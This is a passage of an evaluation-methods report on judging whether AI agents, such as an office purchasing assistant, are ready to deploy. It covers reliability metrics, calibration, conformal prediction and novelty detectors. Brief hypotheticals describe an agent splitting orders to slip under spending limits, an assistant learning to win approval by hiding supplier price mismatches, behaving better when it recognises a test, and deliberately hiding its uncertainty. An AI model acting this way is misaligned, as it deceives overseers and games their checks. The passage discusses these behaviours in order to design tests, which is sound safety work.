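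Even a perfectly random sample of real traffic will usually miss rare events. A kind of request that makes up one in 10,000 tasks has an 82% chance of not appearing in a sample of 2,000, yet at 200 tasks a day it would arrive about once every 50 days. The discovery rate is therefore more useful for holding back a release than for approving one. If new kinds of request keep appearing in the sample, the tests have not covered the target environment.

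Measuring coverage can also show how much of a claim is untested. The claim about the office assistant is that it makes a serious error in fewer than one task in 4,000. If 3% of tasks are of a kind that no test has included, the claim can be true only if the assistant's serious error rate on those tasks is below one in 120, even if it makes no errors on the other 97%. No test has measured that rate.

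## Measure competence

Coverage shows which situations the tests included, but not how well the agent handled them. The obvious measure of competence is the share of test tasks the agent gets right. This number alone doesn't show whether the agent would get the same task right again, whether it stayed within its limits, or how well it would do in a different environment.

### One success or eight in a row

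Testers who run each task several times can report three numbers. Average success, or pass@1, is the chance that a single try succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. If every try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ  and  pass^k = pᵏ

For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the two move apart quickly:

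| Tries (k) | At least one succeeds | All succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 99% | 81% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 66% |
| 8 | 99.999999% | 43% |

The relevant metric depends on whether someone can choose among several attempts. A programmer who can run eight attempts through reliable checks and keep one that passes can use pass@8, the chance that at least one of the eight succeeds. If an AI office assistant prepares an order every morning and nobody chooses among versions, the company needs pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

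The 43% figure assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, while another always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth. Both average 90%. If testers repeat each task eight times, the first agent gets all eight attempts right on 43% of tasks and the second on 90%. Pass^k can therefore help testers distinguish consistent failures from random ones, which Rabanser and colleagues noted is impossible with a success rate alone. Over eight different tasks drawn at random, however, both agents have the same 43% chance of making no mistakes. The second agent is still easier to manage, because testers can identify the tasks it always fails and exclude them from its work.

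Testers estimate pass^k from n tries by calculating the share of all possible groups of k tries that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in five of six tries, 5 of the 15 possible groups of four leave out the failure, so pass^4 is 33%. Pass@4 is 100%, because every group of four includes at least one success.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, applied these measures to questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with four slightly different versions of a question. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The strictest score is the chance that a model answers all four versions correctly on four tries each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

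| Model | Single try | At least one of 16 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The middle column barely distinguishes the best model from the worst, while the last column shows large differences between models that look close on a single try. The last column also shows that errors cluster. If Claude Opus 5.5 had an independent 91.2% chance of being right on every try, it would get all 16 right only 23% of the time. Averaged across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries.

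Failure on one version of a question only weakly predicted failure on the others. In one family of four versions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, with 78 errors in 108 tries, while the other three together produced 11 errors. A tester who had used one wording per task could easily have missed the problem. This matters in an unfamiliar environment, where even routine requests will differ slightly from those tested.

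With more reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 35.3% to 67.6% on the strictest score, so a readiness claim should specify the effort setting along with the model.

These failure rates don't apply to ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a panel had failed. The models also answered single questions without tools, whereas an agent takes many steps and can make an error at each. And the scoring counts a refusal as a failure, even though refusing is very different from paying the wrong supplier when an agent can move money.

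### Success within limits

An agent can finish a task by breaking a rule. The office assistant might split a large order into two that each fall below the spending limit. A tester who checks only whether the goods were ordered would record a success.

Testers have to score each run for both success and violations, because separate totals don't show how often the assistant completed a task without breaking a limit. Suppose it completes 95% of its tasks and breaks a limit in 3% of all tasks. Its clean-success rate could be as high as 95%, if every violation happened in a task it failed, or as low as 92%, if every violation happened in a task it completed. In the latter case, some of its success may depend on breaking the rules. Testers also need to count violations across all runs, because the clean-success rate treats a clumsy draft and an emptied mailbox as equal failures.

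*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) gave an early example of such scoring. An agent flew a simulated fighter jet against an ammunition store guarded by missiles, which might have a longer range than before. The agent earned a full point only if it destroyed the store in time with no friendly casualties, and half a point if it called off the mission safely.

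The rule works for a single mission, but not when scores are averaged across missions. An agent that wins 60% of its missions and loses the jet in the other 40% averages 0.6 points, while one that always turns back averages 0.5. The first agent therefore ranks higher, however much a jet costs.

### Adding unlike scores

Combining several measures in one index makes this problem worse. The simplest mistake is to add numbers on different scales. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*, describe this mistake in a competition for industrial maintenance agents with 149 registered teams. The final score gave 90% of the weight to scores out of 100 and 10% to a measure of matching meaning that ran from 0 to 1, so this measure could add at most 0.05 points. Putting all the scores on one scale would have swapped the top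 two teams. Patel and colleagues tried 80 combinations of weights and scales, and the official winner came first in only 44% of them.

Anyone can fix a scale. It is harder to decide whether strength in one area should make up for weakness in another. The ProofAgent Index, which Bousetouane proposes for release decisions, combines four scores out of 100:

- Evaluation (E): how the agent behaves under adversarial and ordinary tests
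- Context (Q): the quality of its instructions, tool descriptions and guardrails
- Compliance (C): evidence that it meets the applicable rules
- Governance (G): whether someone owns, approves and monitors it

The index is the geometric mean of the four scores, (E × Q × C × G)^¼, so a low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Certain findings, such as a critical safety failure, also cap the index just below the level needed for release.

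Bousetouane tested the index on 12 configurations, which combined two fields (healthcare and finance), three models and either a weak or a strong context. He computed the index from 25 conversation turns for each configuration, then used ten more turns with different traps to decide whether the configuration passed or failed. Eight failed and four passed. Matching each failing configuration with each passing one gives 32 pairs. The index ranked 31 pairs correctly and tied on one, which gives the reported accuracy of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance.

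The tied pair shows what the index can hide:

| Configuration | E | Q | C | G | Index | Later test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare, weakest model, strong context | 52 | 92 | 92 | 93 | 80 | Failed |
| Finance, middle model, strong context | 96 | 72 | 75 | 79 | 80 | Passed |

Good paperwork compensated for an agent that behaved badly in about half of what it was tested on, and the two came out equal.

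Bousetouane's published scores also weaken the case for combining them. Every failing configuration scored 53 or lower on behaviour and every passing one scored 96 or higher, so the behaviour score alone sorts all 12 correctly, although the paper reports an accuracy of only 0.80 for it. The paper also attributes a small improvement to the cap, but every configuration that triggered the cap already scored below it. Compliance and governance may well be good reasons to block a release, but then they should be separate conditions.

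Bousetouane's company develops both the index and the software that ran the tests. That software also supplied the traps for both sets of turns, in the same two fields, so the test used new questions in the same environment.

In a larger run of 10,000 turns, many of them deliberate traps, the middle model produced defects on 49.8% of turns with a weak context and 0.5% with a strong one. The strong context changed the instructions, tools and guardrails all at once, so nobody can tell which mattered most, but the score clearly depended on more than the model.

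### Does a good score predict performance elsewhere?

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, argue that a leaderboard should rank agents by predictive validity, which they define as the correlation between an agent's rank in the test and its rank outside it. A rank correlation of 1 means that the order stays the same, and 0 means that the first ranking reveals nothing about the second. They propose to measure it under three shifts of increasing severity:

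- unseen tasks of the same kinds
- a type of machine that the first ranking left out
- reworded tasks, with renamed equipment, different dates or irrelevant details

They would give up their position if certain conditions were met, including that the correlation falls below 0.85 under at least two of the shifts. But they have not run the experiment, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

In the maintenance competition, teams developed their agents on 11 public tasks, and the organisers then ran the best entries on 11 hidden tasks about types of equipment the teams had not seen. The correlation between public and hidden ranks was 0.69 on the planning track, with 20 teams, and −0.13 on the execution track, with 13 teams.

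Patel and colleagues conclude that public execution scores do not predict hidden performance, but 13 teams are too few to support such a strong claim. The 95% interval for the correlation between public and hidden scores runs from about −0.64 to +0.45. Each task was worth about nine points, and the 13 teams had only five different public scores. All the teams also used the same language model, so they may have been close in ability, and luck on a few tasks could have changed their order. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* treats the result as only suggestive, which seems right.

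Broader evidence comes from Exgentic, a comparison of general-purpose agents by Bandel and colleagues (2026). *Beyond Static Leaderboards* reports that Exgentic's rank correlations across six quite different benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the better of two agents on one benchmark also does better on another about 61% of the time at a correlation of 0.32, and about 83% of the time at 0.85. A buyer who chooses an agent by its benchmark score may therefore do well or do little better than chance, depending on how closely the benchmark resembles the work.

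Even a perfect correlation would not establish readiness, because it reflects only how the agents rank. On the planning track, where the ranking held up fairly well, the average score fell from 54 to 43. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* also describes PHMForge, a set of tasks on predicting machine failures, where the pass rate was 84.1% for bearings and 42.7% for motors. When the requests imitated the vague way operators talk, the pass rate fell from 80.6% to 48.6%. If every agent lost half its score in the target environment, the ranking would be unchanged, but the best agent might be unusable. Predictive validity helps evaluators choose which agent to test further, but they still have to measure that agent's failure rate in the target environment.

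### What a time horizon measures

The best-known competence score for agents is the time horizon, from the non-profit evaluator METR. METR times people on a set of tasks and gives the same tasks to models. It then fits a curve of each model's success rate against the time a person needs, and reports the task length at which success falls to 50%. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

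METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rejects the conclusion that such a model can handle any office job that takes a clerk ten minutes, because the tasks tested come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision. That ratio comes from older models. If it still held, a horizon of 27 hours would shrink to between 16 and 40 minutes for such tasks. The gap may have narrowed since, but visual perception still accounted for 73% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined.

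AI models are also weak at tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. OpenAI's models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the size of this gap. He calculates that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's in-house work and 41 times as long as those on Google's. The exact ratios are unreliable because he compares an extrapolation with different kinds of tasks, but the direction of the gap matches OpenAI's own finding.

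A 50% horizon is also a poor guide to which tasks an agent can do reliably. METR points out that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. To measure a 99% horizon, it would need about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, but it comes from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, so a model that improves on very long tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

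Time horizons are also an uneven scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for the systems. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

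Individual horizons are imprecise too. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times could move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, while the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The measure is good for tracking progress on software tasks, which is its main purpose, but it isn't meant to give an agent's failure rate in a setting such as a purchasing office.

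### The right skills for the wrong aim

An agent can keep its skills in a new environment and still do the wrong thing. During training, it may have learned an aim that happened to coincide with the intended one, and it keeps pursuing that aim when the two no longer match. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. An early example is the maze agent that Déletang and colleagues described, which still walked to one end of the maze without trouble but was following the floor instead of the pill. The mice that Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained in 2025 are a more recent example, as they could head for the usual corner wherever the cheese was.

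Repeating the tests in the source environment cannot reveal whether the agent has learned the intended aim or a substitute. If the cheese is always in the corner, a mouse that always runs to the corner succeeds on all eight tries, and its pass^8 is 100%. The tester has to build cases in which the intended aim and a likely substitute require different actions. In each run, the agent then achieves the intended aim, the substitute, or neither.

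An ordinary success rate doesn't distinguish an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal from one that lacks the skill to reach its goal. Suppose a tester moves the cheese in 100 mazes and a mouse misses it in 80. If the mouse ran straight to the cheese's old corner in 78 of those 80, it navigates well, and more practice at navigating won't help. If it wandered in all 80, it may navigate badly.

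Approval is a likely substitute for the office assistant. Suppose the developers trained it to prepare orders that reviewers approve. In the sandbox, the reviewers check everything, so an approved order is nearly always correct. In the live office, they are busy and approve orders that look tidy. An assistant that had learned to win approval would have an excellent approval rate in both places.

To tell the two aims apart, testers could plant orders where the supplier's price doesn't match the contract and see whether the assistant points this out, even though a reviewer would approve the order faster if it kept quiet. (If the assistant recognises the order as a test, it may behave better than usual, which is the problem of evaluation awareness.)

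Language models show a milder version of the same pattern. In about 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues collected, the model solved the well-known form of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that made the question different. The percentage is approximate because an AI judge sorted the answers. The models may do this out of habit rather than in pursuit of an aim, but the error is hard to catch for the same reason. The reasoning can be sound and the answer correct for a different question from the one asked.

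A wrong aim does more harm when the assistant is skilled. If the assistant can't use the purchasing system, its faulty order never reaches a supplier, but if it uses the system well, a reviewer approves the order and it arrives complete and on time.

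## Measure calibration and the ability to stop or ask

No set of tests covers everything, so an agent in a new environment will eventually get a task it can't do. It will do less harm if it then stops or asks for help. One way to decide when to stop or ask is to use the agent's confidence, but this works only if that confidence falls when the chance of success does.

### Calibration error

Suppose the office assistant gives a confidence for each of 1,000 test tasks. Testers group the tasks by confidence and compare the average confidence in each group, or bin, with the share of tasks that succeeded:

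| Confidence | Tasks | Average confidence | Successes | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 100 | 60% | 50 | 50% | 10 points |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 216 | 72% | 8 points |
| 90–100% | 600 | 95% | 552 | 92% | 3 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the share of tasks in each bin:

0.1 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.2 percentage points, or 0.052

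The result depends partly on where the testers draw the lines between bins, so they should do this before they see the data.

Confidence can have a low calibration error without being useful. The assistant succeeds on 818 of the 1,000 tasks, so if it reported 81.8% confidence every time, its calibration error would be zero, but nobody could tell from its confidence which tasks to check. Testers also need to measure how well confidence separates successes from failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. It is 0.5 if confidence separates them no better than chance and 1 if it separates them perfectly.

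If the assistant hands every task below 90% confidence to staff, it does 600 tasks itself and fails 48 of them, or 8%, compared with 18.2% if it does everything. But staff then have to do the other 400 tasks, including 266 that the assistant would have done correctly.

The average can also hide severe overconfidence on one class of tasks. Suppose 60 of the 600 high-confidence tasks are purchase orders with scanned attachments, and the assistant gets 22 of these right and 530 of the other 540. The assistant is 58 points overconfident on the scanned orders and 3 points underconfident on the rest, which averages out to the 3-point gap in the table. The scanned orders account for 38 of the 48 failures, but testers would notice the problem only if they calculated the gap for those orders separately.

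Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, found a milder case of miscalibration in a program that monitors coding agents and predicts whether they will succeed. When Cao tested it on agents that were not in its training data, its calibration differed little between most pairs of agents. But the program was about 14 points overconfident when it predicted that GPT-5 mini would succeed, and about 11 points overconfident when it predicted that Claude Opus 4.6 would fail. A second benchmark didn't confirm either error, so these errors may not be general features of those models.

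Testers also have to measure calibration on whole tasks. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task with two steps, each of which succeeds half the time. An agent that reports 50% for each step is perfectly calibrated on each step, and multiplying the two gives a 25% chance of completing the task. But if the same coin flip decides both steps, the true chance is 50%, and if the second step succeeds only when the first fails, it is zero. Its experiments with four models also showed that averaging over all stages of a run could hide overconfidence that appeared only late in the run.

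### Confidence in a new setting

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran an early large test of calibration under shift. They trained image classifiers on ordinary pictures and tested them on pictures with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. One method they tried was temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's confidence to fit held-out data from the source. Another was an ensemble, which averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks. These are the calibration errors across the distorted versions of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images:

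| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Temperature scaling worked well when the shift was small, but for a quarter of the distorted versions its error was 0.18 or more. The ensemble also got worse, but by less. Good calibration in the source therefore didn't guarantee it elsewhere.

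Language-model agents can be badly calibrated even without an obvious shift. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 difficult programming tasks to three models, none of which is still current. A second agent built on the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUROC |
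|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The low AUROC values are a more serious problem than the overconfidence, because no confidence threshold would separate the good solutions from the bad ones very well. Estimates made during the work were little better. GPT-5.2 Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 usually lowered their estimates as they worked, but by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones.

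Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2 Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. But rescaling GPT-5.2 Codex's ordinary estimates reduced its error to 0.01. Rescaling leaves the order of the estimates unchanged, so it didn't help identify the bad solutions. It also requires known outcomes from similar tasks, which an evaluator usually lacks for an unfamiliar environment.

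Training can improve calibration further. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained an agent in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and rewarded it for step-by-step confidence that matched the final outcome. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, but found it harder to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. This is enough to decide which tasks to hand over at the start, but it helps less with deciding when to stop partway through.

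Some evidence suggests that such improvements carry over to new settings. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems and found that calibration gains largely held on other sets of questions. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) trained a separate program on varied agent runs to estimate whether a run would succeed. The program had the lowest calibration error of the methods compared on GAIA, a set of tasks not used in its training. These results are evidence that calibration doesn't always collapse when the setting changes, but even the lowest error of several methods may be too large to rely on.

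An agent's tools also affect its calibration. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools for gathering evidence, such as web search, systematically made agents overconfident. If the office assistant gains web search when it moves to the live company, the calibration measured in the sandbox may no longer hold.

### Whether an agent waits for good evidence

Testers can check when an agent chooses to answer instead of asking how confident it is. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) did this for search agents, which look up information to answer questions. In the paper, an agent was well calibrated if it answered when, and only when, it had found clear and sufficient evidence. A language model labeled the evidence in 28,493 runs by small models with about seven billion parameters.

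| | Untrained model | Trained with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Answered without good evidence | 63.1% | 35.3% |
| Failed to answer despite good evidence | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| Combined calibration error | 0.329 | 0.309 |

Training made the agents much less likely to answer too soon and somewhat more likely to hold back for no reason. The combined error barely changed, so an evaluator who looked only at that figure would miss both effects.

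The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% when they answered without it. Waiting for evidence helped, but an agent that always waited for good evidence could still be wrong about two-thirds of the time. Good evidence therefore can't be the only condition for an assistant to place an order.

### A threshold from held-out data

Conformal prediction is a way to choose a threshold that guarantees a maximum error rate, even if the agent's confidence is poorly calibrated. For example, if the assistant has to find the right supplier record for each order, the company can use conformal prediction to set a threshold that keeps the right record among the candidates at least 95% of the time.

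1. Testers collect 99 orders that played no part in developing the assistant and for which they know the right record.
2. The assistant gives each possible record a probability. The record's score is one minus this probability, so a high score means that the assistant considers the record unlikely.
3. Testers sort the scores of the 99 right records from lowest to highest and take the 95th as the threshold. With n orders and a tolerated error rate α, they would take the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
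4. For each new order, the assistant keeps every record that scores no higher than the threshold. If exactly one remains, it goes ahead. Otherwise, it asks the clerk.

If the new order is like the other 99, the score of its right record is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. That score therefore has a 95% chance of being in the first 95 places, in which case the assistant keeps the right record.

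The 5% limit applies to all orders together, including those that go to the clerk. If only half of the orders leave a single record, all the errors could be in that half, and the assistant would be wrong on up to 10% of the orders it handles alone. The limit doesn't apply to each class of orders separately, so scanned orders could still go wrong far more often than the rest.

The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the held-out cases and the new case were equally likely to appear in any order. A change in the mix of cases breaks this assumption. Suppose the assistant drops the right record for 4% of English orders and 20% of Chinese ones. If Chinese orders make up 5% of the held-out set but 60% of live use, the error rate rises from 4.8%, which is within the limit, to 13.6%.

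Testers can sometimes repair this by giving more weight to the held-out cases that resemble those in the target. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) applies this method to language models. It doesn't need correct answers from the target, but it does need enough of the target's prompts to estimate how they differ from the source's, so an evaluator who has no sample of live requests can't use it.

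Reweighting doesn't help if the inputs stay the same and the model responds to them differently. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) calibrates a model while it answers questions alone, then puts it in a group where it reads other agents' answers. The questions haven't changed, but the other answers influence the model, so the original guarantee no longer holds. An attacker who controls those answers can cause this deliberately.

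Exchangeability can fail even in a familiar environment, because each step an agent takes depends on the earlier ones. Testers can avoid this problem by treating each whole task as one case, provided the tasks don't affect each other.

### Detectors of unfamiliar situations

Developers can also add a separate detector that raises an alarm when a situation looks unlike the training environment. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* describes one for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Five neural networks learn to reconstruct the state that follows each state in training, which they do accurately for common steps and poorly for rare ones. The researchers recorded the reconstruction errors in the training environment and used them to set a threshold, as in conformal prediction. The alarm goes off when all five errors reach the threshold.

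They tested the detector on four simulated control tasks, including landing a spacecraft and balancing a pole, running 2,000 episodes of each. Half the episodes used the unchanged training environment, a quarter disturbed the agent's actions, and a quarter changed physical properties such as gravity. The AUROC, here the chance that the detector rates an unfamiliar case as more suspicious than a familiar one, was between 0.76 and 0.88 overall and between 0.73 and 0.81 for changes to the environment alone.

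The paper claims a guarantee on the share of unfamiliar steps that the detector catches, but this needs the further assumption that unfamiliar steps are harder to reconstruct than familiar ones. Data from the training environment can show how often familiar steps will cause an alarm, but how many unfamiliar steps the detector will catch depends on the new environment. The paper acknowledges that a high detection rate also brings many false alarms.

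Gradual changes cause other problems. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) slowly corrupted the sensor readings of four simulated walking robots. A model predicted each robot's next reading, and detectors raised an alarm when the prediction errors became unusual. Each episode had 300 normal steps followed by 700 with drift, and Hong ran 80 episodes for each combination of settings.

The detectors almost never detected drift below a certain rate and nearly always did above it. Within three of the four environments, a simple formula based on the detector's settings explained 89% to 97% of the variation in this critical rate. A single formula for all four environments explained only 45%. So an engineer who knows how sensitive an alarm is on one robot can't assume it will be equally sensitive on another.

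At one rate of drift, the one-legged robot Hopper fell after an average of 25 steps, before the detector raised an alarm, because the detector needed about 50 steps of drift. Hopper also fell in about half of the episodes with almost no drift. None of the detectors raised an alarm for drift that rose and fell in a regular cycle. The comparison with steady drift is uneven, though, because at the same setting the steady drift ended up 700 times as large as the peak of the cyclical drift.

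### Unfamiliar and dangerous situations

How unfamiliar a situation looks doesn't reliably show how dangerous it is. *A Decision Metric for the Use of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Selby and Staley, 2022) proposed a signal for when to replace a trained agent with another controller, and tested it by changing the background colour in the video game Breakout. The signal detected most of the new colours, but the paper didn't report whether the agent played any worse. In an office, a supplier's new logo would be a similarly irrelevant change, but an ordinary-looking invoice with a new bank account number could be fraud.

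Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, compared several novelty detectors for reinforcement learning and found that harmless unfamiliar events were difficult to distinguish from potentially unsafe ones. They also found that standard tests of these detectors can be misleading, depending on what the tester counts as unknown. A detector can therefore score well at recognising novelty without making the system much safer.

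False alarms also take up the time of the people who respond to them. The office assistant handles 200 tasks a day, and 40 of them need approval from reviewers who can check 60 a day. If 3% of tasks are of a new kind, a detector that catches all six and raises a false alarm on 15% of the rest will flag about 35 tasks a day. Even if a fifth of those needed approval anyway, the reviewers would have 68 tasks to check. They would have to ignore some alarms or approve tasks without reading them properly.

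### Learning when to ask for help

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Benjamin Plaut argues that developers can't prepare an agent for every situation, so they should train it to recognise unfamiliar ones and respond cautiously, for example by asking a person for help or switching to a safe fallback such as doing nothing. This would need less supervision than having someone watch every action.

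Plaut and colleagues tested the idea in the video game CoinRun. An agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right end of the level, and succeeded about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the wall. They then let the agent hand control to an expert for the rest of the level, and compared rules for when to do so.

Several sophisticated detectors did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. Two simple rules worked best. Under one, the agent asked when even its most likely action had a low probability. Under the other, it had a fixed chance of asking at every step, so the longer it went without finishing, the more likely it was to have asked. Plaut points out that the second rule works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If touching the wall were fatal, the request would often come too late.

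A test with language models was more encouraging. Plaut and colleagues gave 12 models 144 tasks with simulated tools and told them to quit if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information. Another language model scored each run's safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Average safety rose by 0.40, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Just mentioning that they could quit raised safety by 0.17. The experiment didn't include a prompt that urged safety without offering the option to quit, so part of the improvement may have come from the reminder to be careful.

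There is also a mathematical result. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, consider an agent that can't safely learn by trial and error because some mistakes are permanent. It can ask a mentor, who demonstrates what to do. They prove that an algorithm exists for which both regret and the number of requests grow more slowly than the number of steps, T. Regret is the gap between the mentor's expected total reward and the agent's. In symbols,

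regret(T) / T → 0  and  requests(T) / T → 0

For example, an agent whose requests grew in proportion to √T might ask 100 times in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in its first million. The total would keep rising, but the rate would fall from 1% to 0.1%. A permanent loss of reward early on would add to the regret at every later step, so the chance of such a loss must also become small as T grows.

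The proof assumes that a mentor is always available and that what the agent learns in one state also applies to similar states, though less reliably the more they differ. The algorithm must also calculate exactly how similar two states are, which Plaut calls unrealistic. The guarantee is only that the agent comes close to the mentor's performance, so it is weak if the mentor is poor. And since the result concerns long-run averages, it doesn't give a company a failure rate for the first month.

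Plaut and Sarah Liaw proved a related result for an agent that has no mentor but can always switch to a safe fallback. The agent starts with familiar situations and gradually tries less familiar ones. The result requires that rewards don't drop suddenly as situations become less familiar, and that each situation is independent of the last. An agent's own actions usually violate the second condition.

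### An agent that doesn't know it should ask

An agent that doesn't recognize what it doesn't know has no reason to ask for help. The CoinRun agent could be entirely sure of its route to the wall, and the reviewers in the study by Kaddour and colleagues were often confident about solutions that failed.

Plaut's theorem is a partial answer, because the agent in the proof only has to notice that its situation differs from those it has seen. It can do this however confident it is, and without realising that it is wrong. Plaut also considers an agent that hides its uncertainty on purpose, and replies that asking for help should be part of training, not a way to catch a misaligned agent after release. Developers would design the agent to be uncertain about its true objective, so that it has an incentive to ask.

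The reply is sound as far as the theorem goes, but it depends on a good measure of similarity, so someone still has to know which differences matter in the target environment. Moving a coin changes only a small part of the picture but reverses the direction the agent should go. Plaut suggests this is why the sophisticated detectors failed, and lists as an open question whether standard detectors measure the right kind of similarity.

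Testers can at least check whether the agent stops when it should. For the office assistant, they could plant payroll requests, oversized mailboxes and invoices with changed bank details among ordinary tasks. They should count missed stops and needless stops separately, since an assistant that refused every task would have no missed stops. These tests cover only the dangers someone thought of, so the approval rules should stay in force no matter how confident the assistant is.

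## Why good scores in one environment do not establish readiness in another

Suppose that every task an AI office assistant does takes ten steps. It gets an ordinary step right 99.9% of the time. But one special step, choosing between two suppliers with nearly identical names, succeeds only 70% of the time. If the steps are independent and the assistant never repairs an error, its chances of completing a task correctly are

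- without the special step: 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 99.0%
- with the special step: 0.999⁹ × 0.70 ≈ 69.4%

The special step comes up in 2% of sandbox tasks and 60% of tasks at a branch office that buys from many family firms. The assistant always reports 98% confidence.

| | Sandbox (source) | Branch (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with the special step | 2% | 60% |
| Overall success | 98.4% | 81.2% |
| Reported confidence | 98% | 98% |
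| Overconfidence | None | 17 points |

The assistant is well calibrated in the sandbox but badly overconfident at the branch because the mix of tasks is different. The assistant itself has not changed, and no step has become harder.

More sandbox tests would not reveal the problem. With 12,000 tests, the margin of error on the 98.4% would be about 0.2 points, but the figure would still be wrong for the branch. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists three things an evaluation needs to support conclusions about deployment: enough tests to separate signal from noise, test inputs that represent the deployment, and robustness beyond the particular items tested. The sandbox has enough tests, but its tasks don't represent the branch.

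The assistant's success rate is 0.990 − 0.296q, where q is the share of tasks with the special step. A company that needs 95% success can therefore use the assistant only where q is below about 13.5%. Testers can estimate 0.990 and 0.296 in the sandbox, but q depends on the branch.

Even the sandbox estimates may be imprecise, because only about 20 of every 1,000 sandbox tasks contain the special step. If 14 of those 20 succeed, the 95% interval for success on such tasks is 46% to 88%. An evaluator who knew that q was 60% could then predict only that the assistant would succeed on 67% to 92% of tasks at the branch.

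### The argument in four steps

The same reasoning applies to agents in general:

1. The evidence from the source is compatible with more than one target.
2. The agent would keep failures below the stated level in some of those targets and exceed it in others.
3. An evaluator who has only the source evidence must give the same verdict for all of them. Approval would release the agent where it is unsafe, and refusal would keep it out of places where it would do well.
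4. A verdict that fits each target therefore needs information that separates the targets, which has to come from outside the source tests.

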